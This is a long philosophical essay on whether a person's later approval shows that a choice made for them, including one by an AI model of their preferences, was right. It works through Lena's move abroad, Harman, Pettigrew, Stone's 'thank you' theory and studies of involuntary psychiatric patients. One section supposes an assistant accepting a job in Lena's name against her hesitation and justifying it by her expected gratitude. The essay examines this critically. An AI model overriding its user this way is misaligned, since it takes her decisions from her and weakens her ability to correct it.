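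Bruno and colleagues got no usable answers from 103 of the 168 people they invited. Depending on how those 103 felt, the share of all 168 who were happy could have been between 28% and 89%. Even the lower figure might surprise many healthy people. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that earlier research found that patients' quality of life is better than their carers and relatives assume. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients who had survived from 2007 to 2013 and were still answering questionnaires. Nearly three quarters of them reported a stable or better quality of life at the end.

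Panel studies survey the same people every year, so researchers can compare life satisfaction before and after a disability begins. Richard Lucas (2007) used a German panel in which 679 people became disabled and a British panel in which 272 did. Their satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) also used British data and estimated that people recovered about 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was. The two analyses disagree about how much people adapt, but neither found full adaptation. That finding is compatible with the interviews, since a person can honestly call their life good and still be less satisfied than before.

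### Two groups who have been there

People with first-hand experience don't always agree, so developers can't simply treat experience as the missing information and ask whoever has it. Smith and colleagues found one such disagreement in *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006). A colostomy is an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. Smith and colleagues surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public online.

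They used a *time trade-off*, which asks how much life a person would give up to avoid a condition. Someone who considers ten years with a colostomy as good as eight years in full health gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.8. Former patients gave it a much lower value than current patients did.

Mill wanted to leave such comparisons to people who knew both conditions, and everyone in both patient groups had lived with and without a colostomy. The groups differed in whether they still had one. Current patients may have adapted to the bag, or former patients may have forgotten how tolerable it was. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and the groups may have differed from the start. A patient who expects a reversal may put less effort into getting used to the bag, and so may have worse memories of it. "What someone would want if they knew what it was like" therefore doesn't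 identify a single answer here. An AI that learned from current patients would build a different model from one that learned from former patients, and for each model there could be patients with experience of both conditions who agreed with it.

If Lena goes home after two years, she may likewise describe her time abroad more harshly than she did while there. The later description wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

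### When the rating changes but the life doesn't

Suppose Lena has dinner with somebody about once a fortnight throughout her time abroad. She rates her social life 4 out of 10 in the first year and 7 in the second, because she now uses 7 for any week that includes some company. Only her use of the scale has changed, so she is no more content than before, and her higher rating is not evidence about the decision. Health researchers call this *response shift*. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz's influential 1999 model also applies the term to changes in what people value and in what they take "quality of life" to mean. Those changes are closer to real adaptation.

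Sen's widows, for example, may have felt as ill as the widowers did but kept the word "ill" for something worse. Patients and healthy people may also use the same scale differently. *It must be awful for them* (2006) warns that, if they do, saying either group misjudges the condition may be too simple.

One way to look for response shift is to ask people to rate their past again by their present standards. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, 44 people with spinal cord injuries rated their health in three interviews. Their average rating fell by 0.02 between the second and third interviews, on a scale from 0 to 1. But at the third interview, they rated their health at the time of the second as 0.06 lower than their current health, so they recalled a small improvement that their original ratings didn't show. Their standards may have changed, or they may have expected to improve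 and adjusted their memories to fit. Both differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

Better questions can reduce the problem. Bruno and colleagues had each patient set the ends of the scale as the best period of their life before the illness and the worst period they had ever known. Developers could ask Lena how many evenings she spends alone, or what pay cut she would accept to do the same work at home. A shift in how people use a scale can't easily explain the colostomy results, because people answer a time trade-off in years of life instead of giving a mark out of ten.

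### Telling adaptation from learning

Suppose that after two years Lena's old employer unexpectedly offers her a job as good as the one she has now. If within a week she is talking about Sunday lunches and looking up her friends' new addresses, then by Elster's test her indifference to them was an adaptation. If she would still rather stay, because the work abroad matters more to her than she expected, she has probably learned something.

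The developers could use this to learn more from her approval. In the earlier example, 82 of 100 people approved of moving abroad, and the model had been right about 54 of them. Suppose all 82 now receive a real offer to return, and that 9 of the 54 waver, along with 14 of the 28 whom the model got wrong. (These figures are also invented.) The model was right about 45 of the 59 who don't waver, so the probability that it is right is about 0.76 for someone whose approval is firm, compared with 0.66 based on approval alone. For someone who wavers, the probability is about 0.39.

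An AI could apply this test without any theory of what is good for Lena, since it only has to compare her preferences before and after the offer. But the test is sometimes wrong, because an adaptation can become a habit that persists after the offer, and someone who has learned a great deal may still waver out of homesickness. Some people also want things *because* they can't have them, which Elster called counteradaptive preference. Lena might long for her father's kitchen only until she could go back to it, in which case returning the option would show that her regret was false.

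What she knows about the alternative also matters. She remembers home as it was two years ago, but since then one close friend has moved away and another has had twins. The assistant can tell her this, much as the government programme told Nussbaum's villagers about clean water, but it has to choose which facts to mention. Even firsthand knowledge of both options doesn't guarantee agreement, since the colostomy patients had all experienced both conditions and still disagreed.

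The range of options is the hardest criterion to apply neutrally. Lena's approval is more convincing if she had several good alternatives than if she had only one miserable one. But everyone lacks many options, and nobody doubts a person's contentment because they can't fly. To decide which missing options matter, an AI needs some standard of what is worth having. It could use Lena's own standard and count only the options she asked about or said she wanted before she left. That avoids imposing the developers' values, but it gives her preferences from two years ago authority over her present ones, and it fails for people like the villagers, who had never heard of what they were missing.

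To apply Colburn's criterion, the assistant would have to talk to Lena. It could tell her that people often run down what they have lost, and ask whether this might be true of her. If she readily says that she stopped missing her friends because she had to, and that she is happy with how things turned out, nothing about the change is hidden from her. If her contentment depends on believing that her friends were always dull, she may stop being content once she considers the question. She could also invent a better reason on the spot, and the assistant would struggle to tell it from one she already had.

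Because these criteria test the assistant's own model, someone else should set them before Lena answers and then apply them. If she has adapted, her approval is weaker evidence about the model. But that would not be a reason to send her home, because she would have to adapt again there.

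## Whether being glad afterwards shows that a life-changing choice was right

Suppose that Lena meets a man in her first winter abroad, and they have a daughter by the end of the second year. When the developers ask whether she is glad she took the job, she says of course she is, because otherwise her daughter would not exist. She remembers her old life accurately and doesn't disparage it. Few people would call her answer unreasonable, but it gives the developers almost no evidence of what an informed Lena would have wanted two years earlier, before she had a daughter.

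### From "I'll be glad" to "I should"

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an ordinary decision about whether to work on a paper for the evening or go to a movie. She predicts that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow, and concludes that she should work. A fourteen-year-old wondering whether to conceive a child could likewise reason that if she has a baby now, she will love it and won't wish she had waited, so she should have one now. The first argument looks fine and the second looks terrible, but they have the same form.

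By "glad", Harman means that a person prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise, all things considered. They needn't feel cheerful about it. She fills in the missing steps roughly like this:

1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it, and that preference will be reasonable and free of misleading evidence.
2. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something later, when I will be no worse at judging it than I am now, then I should prefer it now.
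3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

The first premise rules out some easy counterexamples, such as a drug that makes people delighted with terrible decisions. Harman calls the second premise *Reflection for Desires*, after a similar principle about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow you will reasonably believe a bridge is unsafe, based on evidence at least as good as today's, then arguably you should believe it now. Harman allows that this may be right for beliefs, because the standard for a belief is always whether it is true, and the truth about the bridge is the same on both days. She denies that preferences have a fixed standard of this kind.

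Harman defends the first premise against the objection that love has warped the young mother's judgment. The mother can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and that she would have been a more responsible parent to a different child, yet still reasonably prefer that her own child exists. The second premise is therefore the false one. At fourteen she could foresee this preference, but it wasn't yet reasonable for her to hold it, because she didn't yet love the child.

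Harman's other main case is about parents deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant, a device that allows some deaf people to perceive sound. If they refuse, he will probably become a happy deaf adult, and deafness will have shaped his friendships, interests and character. They will love him as he is and won't wish he had become a very different person. Unlike the teenage mother's child, Stevie exists whatever his parents choose. Harman assumes that growing up hearing would be considerably better for him and for everyone else affected. If so, people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they ought to care about. Anyone who agrees with Barnes that disability doesn't by itself make a life worse will reject that assumption, but the teenage mother's case alone refutes the second premise.

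Harman still thinks that being glad afterwards is usually some evidence that a choice was right. Working on the paper is the better use of her evening, which explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. She lists four things that undermine this evidence: the gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from a person's inability to identify with who they would otherwise have been. The last happens when, for example, someone who likes challenging authority joins the army and learns to value obedience.

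Lena's daughter is an example of the third, and the developers can't correct for it with the methods that help against forgetting or adaptation. Even if they told Lena everything an informed Lena would have known and showed her what she wrote before she left, she would still judge the move as her daughter's mother. Offering her a job at home wouldn't help much either, because she could take the child with her, so her answer wouldn't show whether she thinks she should have left.

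### Choosing for somebody else

An AI that acts for a person is in the position of someone who says "you'll be glad I did it". Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks when that prediction makes a decision a permissible way to treat the person, even if it isn't the best one available. Most of her cases are about parents and young children, so she can set aside whether the decision-maker has any authority to decide. Lena can speak for herself, so her assistant would also have to establish whether it has that authority.

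Howard considers the principle that you may do something to a person if you can predict that they will later endorse your decision, reasonably and with adequate knowledge. She means that they will approve of the decision itself, not just be happy with the outcome. The principle has some appeal, since parents rely on something like it when they insist on piano lessons. It also makes them think about the child's own future attitudes, which helps when people disagree about what is good for children.

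Her counterexample is a supposedly true story told by the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family explained on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The father, also a clown, might well have predicted his son's gratitude, but nobody thinks that made it permissible to break the boy's legs.

On Harman's account, the prediction that the son will be glad doesn't justify breaking his legs, because he can't identify with the man he would have been. Howard thinks this would rule out too much, since piano lessons and camping trips also shape who a child becomes. She thinks the father's mistake was to consider only one future. The boy will be glad either way, but if his father breaks his legs, he may be glad only because he has few other options and is making the best of them. If his father doesn't, there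 will be no reason to distrust his gladness. A father who compares both futures should therefore not break his son's legs.

Howard therefore requires a decision-maker to consider the person's attitudes in every relevant possible future. A choice is justified if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. She doesn't allow the decision-maker to compare *how* glad the person would be in each future, because the choice changes the values by which the person judges it.

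To meet Howard's condition, Lena's assistant has to predict both how she would view going if she went and how she would view staying if she stayed. Her reaction two years later can test only the first prediction.

### Asking people who have already made the choice

L. A. Paul doubts that people can make such predictions by imagining the life ahead of them. She calls an experience *transformative* if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and it also changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that it isn't rational to choose to have a child, or to remain childless, based on what you think having a child would be like for you. If emigrating is transformative for Lena, "what she would want if she knew what it was like" depends on knowledge that she can get only by going, and going may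 change what she wants.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, makes two replies to Paul. The first is that Paul overstates how little people can know. Harman has a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend raise a baby, so when she had her own child, her love for it felt much as she had imagined. The second is that people can learn how valuable an experience is without being able to imagine it. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, are glad they opened the box, and seem to be living more fulfilling lives. You could then rationally open it with no idea what the experience would be like.

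The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives Paul's answer to the first reply, which is that Harman's experiences with her sister and her friend's baby may have been similar enough that she already knew what becoming a parent was like, in which case it wasn't transformative for her. The article also describes a problem Sarah Moss raised with relying on other people's reports. Suppose 50% of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural can't simply conclude that her own chance is 50%. Similarly, Lena's assistant may know that most people who move abroad are glad they went, but not whether this is true of people who leave an aging father behind.

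We also have reason to distrust unanimous reports. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula invites you to become a vampire, and his minions all tell you that you should obviously accept. But if becoming a vampire makes people love being vampires, the minions would say this whether or not accepting was a good idea for you as you are now. Harman's box is more reassuring because an outsider can also see that the people who opened it are doing well.

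Harman suggests asking people for their reasons. If a mother says her life is better for having had her son, and her main reason is that she wouldn't otherwise have him, she is mostly reporting her attachment. Her opinion is more informative if she can say what she gained and lost by becoming a mother, and what her life would probably have been like otherwise. Harman points out that someone who had a child as a teenager can truthfully say both that she shouldn't have done it and that she is glad she did. The developers could invite a similarly frank answer by asking Lena, "Apart from your daughter, what have you gained and lost by moving?" She may find it hard to set her daughter aside, since so much of the second year was about her. But if she can say nothing else in favour of the move, that suggests she is glad mainly because of her daughter.

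### Weighing the values of different selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes a way to choose when the choice may change what you value. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves who may disagree. The present self decides for the whole group, much as a government decides for citizens with different values. For each possible future, you multiply the value that each self in that future gives to it by a weight for that self, then add up the results.

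In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) illustrates this with two people deciding whether to adopt a child. Happy Parent now slightly prefers to remain childless but would love being a parent. Unhappy Parent now slightly prefers to adopt but would come to value life as a parent very little. In both cases, the present self gets a weight of ¾ and the future self ¼.

| | Value now | Value to the person living that life | Weighted value |
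|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent adopts | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Happy Parent stays childless | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent adopts | 128 | 12 | 99 |
| Unhappy Parent stays childless | 120 | 120 | 120 |

For example, the first weighted value is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. By this method, Happy Parent should adopt and Unhappy Parent should not.

Unhappy Parent would nevertheless be glad to have adopted, because after adopting they would value life as a parent at 12 and a childless life at only 8. Pettigrew thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning makes the wrong comparison here, because it uses only a parent's values to compare the two lives. He would instead compare how much the person would value being a parent if they adopted with how much they would value being childless if they didn't.

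In a simpler example, a cafeteria offers two menus. The first begins with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by sorbet for dessert. The second begins with a pill that makes you hate both, though ice cream slightly less, followed by ice cream for dessert. The first menu is obviously better, even though you will wish its dessert were ice cream.

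On Pettigrew's view, the useful question to ask Lena is therefore how good her life is by her present standards, not whether she is glad she went. The next step would be to estimate how good a life at home would have seemed to her if she had stayed.

One difficulty with his proposal is that someone has to set the weights. Pettigrew thinks each self should usually get some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, but he allows people to give less to a future self in whom they don't recognise themselves. Many people have never thought about how much weight their future selves should get. In the adoption examples the exact weights hardly matter, because Happy Parent should adopt if the future self gets more than about 3% of the weight, and Unhappy Parent should stay childless if it gets more than about 7%. In a closer decision, an assistant that chose the weights for Lena could also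 determine the answer.

The values also have to be on the same scale. If parents use numbers ten times as large as everyone else's, Happy Parent's 128 should be 12.8. The weighted value of adopting then falls from 38 to 9.2, and staying childless becomes the better choice. Pettigrew's calculation would also count a response shift in Lena's ratings as a real gain.

It is also unclear whether future values should count at all before a person has them. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, imagines someone who will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only to make money. The man doesn't think that life is illegitimate, but he sees no attraction in it. The question is whether he must start working towards it now. Shemmer thinks future concerns only sometimes give people reasons in the present. Pettigrew could give the man's future self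 a very small weight, but then even more would depend on how people set the weights.

Pettigrew first used Happy Parent to show that later approval is a bad test of whether a government may steer people's choices. It seemed wrong for officials to push someone towards parenthood just because parenthood would change that person's values. But his own method, with the weights he later chooses, makes the push legitimate.

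### When each life would produce someone who approves of it

Suppose that if Lena had stayed at home, she would have married an old friend, had a son and been just as glad she had stayed. In either life, she would be horrified at the thought of having lived the other. Since she would approve of going whether or not the model was right, her approval is not evidence for or against the model.

Legal scholars have met this problem when judging *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A common test is whether the people affected think themselves better off afterwards. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) finds that this test doesn't give a single answer when people would be content with the results of two or more nudges, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Paul and Sunstein (2025) reach the same conclusion about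 life-changing decisions in *As Judged by Themselves*. They think the effects on people's welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different goods can be compared.

Lena could still choose wrongly even if she would be glad either way. The fourteen-year-old would also be glad either way, since she would love a child she had in her twenties as much as one she had now, but it would still be a mistake for her to conceive now. Howard likewise concludes that when a child would reasonably endorse either decision, the parents have to choose on other grounds.

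An assistant also shouldn't choose the option that would make Lena *more* glad. Harman's example is Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has no more children, she will be mildly glad that she made a prudent decision. But if she has a fifth, she will love it so much that she can't bear the thought of its not existing, so an AI that picked the option she would later approve of most strongly would tell her to have the baby.

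Pettigrew uses the present self's preference to break such ties. Deborah wants a child, but she has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. Whichever child she has, she will love it and prefer its existence to the other's, and Pettigrew supposes she will value her outcome equally either way. Her present preference for waiting therefore breaks the tie. For Lena, this means that what she wanted before she left, once she knew the relevant facts, is better evidence about the model than anything she says after her daughter is born.

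Her later answers are still useful in some ways. She can say whether the model's other forecasts came true, such as that the work would interest her and that her father would manage without her. Her regret may also be more revealing than usual, because so much in her new life makes her want to approve of it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 98% of people like her approve when the model is right and 90% approve when it is wrong. If the model initially has a 0.6 probability of being right, her approval raises that only to 0.62, while her regret lowers it to 0.23.

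Lena's approval may also be good for her in itself. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, considers the theory that people benefit when their desires come true, and argues that this includes desires about the past. In Choo's example, Helen sang karaoke as a student without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. If she did, Choo thinks she benefits at fifty, when she has the desire. Lena may benefit now too, because she wants to have moved abroad and did. But if she had stayed and wanted to have stayed, she would have benefited in the same way, so the benefit gives no reason to prefer one life to the other.

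### When only one life would

Now suppose that Lena would be glad if she went and would regret staying if she stayed. By Howard's standard, this justifies going, as long as both attitudes are reasonable and well informed. Harman's cases don't refute this standard, because the people in them would be glad whatever they did. But Harman isn't sure that it is correct. If love can make it reasonable to prefer a worse outcome, some kind of aversion might make it reasonable to regret a better one. She looked for a clear example and didn't find one. For instance, someone might accept torture to save their child's life, but it is hard to see how they could reasonably regret that choice.

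Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent may be a better counterexample. This person would be glad to have adopted and would regret having stayed childless, so they would approve of only one option afterwards. Yet staying childless seems the better choice, because it leads to a life that the person values highly and regrets only slightly. A defender of the principle could reply that the regret is uninformed and would vanish if the childless person understood how little they would have enjoyed being a parent. That may often be true, but someone could know this and still think a parent's life more worthwhile, in which case their regret wouldn't rest on a factual mistake. Approval of only one option is good evidence that it is the right choice, but an assistant should also ask how good each life would be for the person living it.

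To find out whether approval is one-sided, the developers would have to ask people who turned down similar jobs whether they are glad they stayed. If 85% of those who went are glad they went, and 80% of those who stayed are glad they stayed, the approval of those who went is a poor argument for going. If only 30% of those who stayed are glad, the argument is much stronger, though the people who went may have been more likely to enjoy living abroad in the first place. The comparison would be fairer if an employer had more willing applicants than places and chose among them by lottery.

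## Later approval as a justification for overriding people

Suppose the assistant had accepted the job in Lena's name while she was still hesitating. Its developers might say that she would thank it later. Psychiatrists have used the same argument since the 1970s to defend treating people against their will, and researchers have asked patients whether they approved afterwards. Governments rely on a milder version when they steer people's choices about food or pensions.

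### The "thank you" theory

The psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed the theory in his 1975 monograph *Mental Health and Law*. Many American laws allowed doctors to commit someone to hospital only if that person was dangerous. According to Peele's (1976) review of the monograph, Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger. He also feared that a strict test of dangerousness would free the people hospitals could treat and lock up those they couldn't. He proposed asking instead whether a former patient, once rational again, would thank the doctors for the forced treatment.

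Robitscher, another reviewer, quotes a more exact version, in which the question is whether a reasonable person with this illness would give up some freedom, in this particular institution, for treatment that produces a certain range of results in similar cases. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, an incompetent refusal and a decent institution that could be expected to provide treatment.

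The thanks in this theory are therefore a forecast that doctors make on the day of admission about what a reasonable person would accept. This closely resembles the prediction that an informed Lena would take the job. But Stone never thought the forecast was enough by itself, because the patient's refusal also had to be incompetent. Being torn between a job and her father does not make Lena incompetent.

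### Consent after the fact

Philosophers were working on a similar idea at about the same time. In 1972, Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the endorsement constraint) described parents' restrictions as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that they were wise. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, turned this into a general theory of when people may be coerced for their own good, based on their actual consent before or after the interference. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her conditions, under which later consent counts if the person gives it explicitly, or is disposed to give it when asked or when told some relevant information.

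Because of its last part, Carter's condition could be met even if Lena has never said that she approves and no one has asked her, as long as she would approve if she read a certain letter. The assistant would have to predict her answer, using the same model that it used to override her.

Van De Veer later objected that a person might be struck by lightning before giving any consent, so whether the interference was permissible would depend on luck. Chwang (2009) replies in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that prior consent has the same weakness. If someone tampers with the evidence so that a patient's refusal looks like consent, a surgeon might go ahead and operate. The operation was wrong if we judge the surgeon by what the patient really said, but not if we judge by what the surgeon reasonably believed. Chwang thinks we can judge either way as long as we treat earlier and later consent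 alike.

The reply rescues the appeal to later consent, but Chwang acknowledges that it leaves the consent itself with no authority. The justification comes entirely from the reasonable expectation of consent. An assistant that accepts a job for Lena is therefore only as justified as its forecast of her consent makes it that day. Her gladness two years later can't add to this justification, although it may help the developers decide whether to trust the next forecast.

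Chwang also separates consent from gratitude, which critics of Carter had often treated as the same thing. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be glad that the scorpion is gone and still demand the price of the bag. On Chwang's view, consenting afterwards means not minding, to the point of giving up any claim to compensation, and people can do this without being pleased. Developers who want to know whether Lena has ratified what the assistant did should therefore ask whether she has any complaint against it, not whether she is glad about how things turned out.

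Lena could sincerely say "I don't mind" in her second year and take it back in her fifth. Chwang answers that people also waver before an intervention, and mentions Joel Feinberg's suggestion that we go by the decision a person made most voluntarily. He also allows that in intimate matters such as sex, a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given at another time. In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) doubts that later consent can make up for ignoring someone who has withdrawn consent to the use of their body.

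### When the intervention produces the approval

The most serious objection to Carter's theory is that an intervention can cause the approval that is supposed to justify it. A scientist could brainwash passers-by into consenting to whatever he had just done to them. Members of a cult restrict their children and also teach them values that will lead them to approve of the restrictions as adults. But ordinary parents do this too, so a rule against every intervention that influences later consent would rule out raising children at all.

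Chwang argues that when brainwashing reverses an opinion, the earlier opinion counts for more. When a person had no earlier opinion, as with a young child, later approval doesn't count if whatever caused it bypassed the person's ability to reason. A pedestrian you drag back from an unsafe bridge can still think for himself about whether you were right, so his later approval can count.

Chwang acknowledges that he leaves the line between good and bad causes vague, and most of Lena's case lies near that line. Nobody has brainwashed her. She has adapted to a new city, recovered from a bad autumn and had a daughter, and in each case she reasoned normally with feelings that the move gave her. Chwang's test would accept her approval, which is right if the question is whether she may waive a complaint, but that doesn't make her approval good evidence of what she wanted before.

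### What patients said afterwards

Psychiatric researchers have collected data on later approval. For *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, Beck and Golowka (1988) interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital and 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had doubted that hospitalization would help them, and 15 of these had changed their minds by discharge.

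Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, ran a larger study at two American hospitals. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission, 140 of whom were there involuntarily, and reached 270 of them again a few weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had initially said they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 (5%) of the 198 who had initially said they needed it now said they hadn't.

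Patients in Gardner and colleagues' study became more likely to say they had needed hospital, but their answers about how much coercion they had felt, how fairly staff had treated them and how they felt about being admitted did not improve. A better mood after leaving hospital therefore doesn't explain the change. Some patients may have doubted their own objections all along and said so only once nobody was pressing them to go in, but the researchers couldn't tell from their data.

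The 52% figure also overstates the support for the "thank you" theory, because 41% of the patients who saw no need for hospital had entered voluntarily. Among the patients doctors had committed, 61% still thought afterwards that they hadn't needed hospital.

Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues conducted the largest study, *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*. They interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries within a week of admission. Later they asked the patients to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and counted any answer above 5 as approval. The table adds results from linked research in England.

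| Patients | Asked after | Number answering | Thought admission right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 European countries | One month | 1,809 | 55% |
| 11 European countries | Three months | 1,613 | 63% |
| 20 English hospitals | One month | 371 | 45% |
| 20 English hospitals | Three months | 307 | 50% |
| 22 English hospitals | One year | 396 | 40% |

Approval rose during the first three months, when most patients were getting over the acute phase of their illness, but it can fall later. Among 68 people interviewed again a year after discharge, 60% said their involuntary admission had been necessary, down from 72% at first.

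At three months, approval ranged from 46% in one country to 86% in another. The patients' age, sex, diagnosis and symptoms didn't explain the gap. Priebe and colleagues noticed that approval was highest in Slovakia and Germany, which had the most protective laws, and lowest in England, which had the least protective, but they call any explanation based on this pattern speculative. Staff behaviour and people's habits in answering surveys may also differ between countries. An AI company that compared its approval rates in two countries could easily mistake a difference like this for a difference in how accurately its model represented people's preferences.

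These rates also include patients who never objected. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, found that nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. Researchers have to ask the same people before and after, as Gardner and colleagues did, to learn how many change their minds.

### Needing treatment and being grateful for force

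Stone's theory predicts that patients will later be grateful, but there is little sign that they are. Patients in the American study who decided that they had needed hospital remembered just as much coercion as before, and their feelings about it were no more positive. Gardner and colleagues compare this to any ordeal that a disrespectful person forces on us, which we may believe made us stronger without being grateful to that person.

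In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of the patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third said they were pleased about it. If a developer reported the first figure as the "thank you" rate, it would be nearly double the share of patients who said they were pleased.

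Interviews by Katsakou and colleagues help explain the gap. Some patients thought the admission had been an unjust attack on their independence. Others were ambivalent. They agreed they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought a short voluntary stay or help at home might have worked as well. These patients approved of the end but objected to the means, and they could not express both views by answering a single question about whether the admission was "right".

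A few people are truly thankful. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, quotes a former patient who had grown up without parents and called the admission "my first encounter with care".

Later approval also varies with the degree of force, though less than one might expect. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers 1,353 patients in ten European countries. After three months, 57.7% of those who had been forcibly medicated thought their admission justified, compared with 64.6% of the rest. Many patients evidently approve of their admission despite having been forcibly medicated, so a high approval rate doesn't show that staff used no more force than necessary.

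The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, seems right about what later approval can do here. If a reasonable number of patients come to approve, that suggests doctors were right not to give too much weight to their refusals. Their approval doesn't cancel the refusals, though, and the patients were still coerced.

### The patients nobody reached

All these percentages leave out people whom the researchers never interviewed. Gardner and colleagues couldn't follow up with 38% of their patients, mostly because they couldn't find them. About 104 of the original 433 had said they didn't need hospital. If none of the missing patients in that group changed their minds, the share of the group who did so falls from 52% to about 32%. If all of them did, it rises to about 70%.

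The English figures after a year are far more uncertain. Of 1,570 eligible patients, 778 agreed to a first interview and 396 gave a second, so the 40% who approved were about 158 people, or 10% of everyone eligible. The true approval rate among all eligible patients could be anywhere from 10% to 85%, depending on the views of those who gave no second interview.

Researchers usually respond by showing that the missing patients resembled the others in characteristics such as age and diagnosis. Gardner and colleagues could also show that the two groups had started with similar views about whether they needed to be in hospital. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows whether the missing patients' views later changed in the same way. People who are angry with psychiatrists have an obvious reason to avoid another interview about psychiatry. Beck and Golowka were also inadvertently more likely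 to reinterview patients who had done well. An AI company that surveyed only current users would have a worse version of this problem, because someone who resented what the assistant had done would probably have stopped using it.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) argues that governments and employers can steer people's choices if this makes them better off, "as judged by themselves". A cafeteria might put fruit at eye level and cake at the back. Nudging is much gentler than committing someone to hospital, but its justification similarly appeals to the person's own judgment.

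In *Do People Really Want to Be Nudged towards Healthy Lifestyles?* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden asks which of a person's judgments nudging relies on. A diner who reaches for the cake has judged that she wants it, but on New Year's Day she may judge that she should eat less cake. Thaler and Sunstein often appeal to a third judgment, the one she would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited powers of thought and perfect self-control. Sugden doubts that psychology gives any reason to think people have settled preferences of that kind underneath their mistakes. He also points out that a person can wish to eat better without wanting somebody else to arrange it.

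In his 2018 reply, Sunstein sorts nudges into three groups. In the first, people already have a clear aim. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor reminds him. In the second, people know that they lack self-control and welcome help. Sunstein thinks that both groups are large and that the standard works well enough for them.

In the third group of cases, which resemble Lena's two possible families, people would be content either way or the nudge changes their judgment. George gets cheap electricity from coal and is happy with it. The government then switches everyone to wind power at a slightly higher price unless they opt out. George doesn't bother to opt out, and now says he approves of the change. Both policies pass by George's own judgment. For cases like this, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed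 people typically pick when they have to make an active choice.

This answers Sugden for Luke, whose aim is known before anyone nudges him. It is less convincing about self-control. The person who orders cake and the one who regrets it are both making judgments, and calling one of them weak-willed already takes a side. In the third group, Sunstein's first suggestion replaces the person's own judgment with somebody else's view of their welfare. His second is more useful, but only on average. Even if most informed people chose to work abroad when nobody was steering them, we still wouldn't know what Lena would choose, with her father on his own.

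### What an AI could take from this

Luke's doctor is like a satnav following the destination the driver has typed in. So is an assistant that reminds Lena to send an application she has already decided to send, and we can check the reminder against her earlier judgment alone. An assistant that acts on an idealized model of her preferences chooses the goal for her. This is like the case of George's electricity company, where the person's later approval is easiest to get and least informative.

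Developers could borrow some good methods from the hospital studies. They could ask people the same question before and after the override. They could include questions whose answers shouldn't change, to identify people who are merely in a better mood, and ask separately about the result and how the assistant brought it about. The American patients spoke to researchers who didn't work on the wards and who promised confidentiality. Similarly, Lena shouldn't have to give her verdict to the assistant she is judging.

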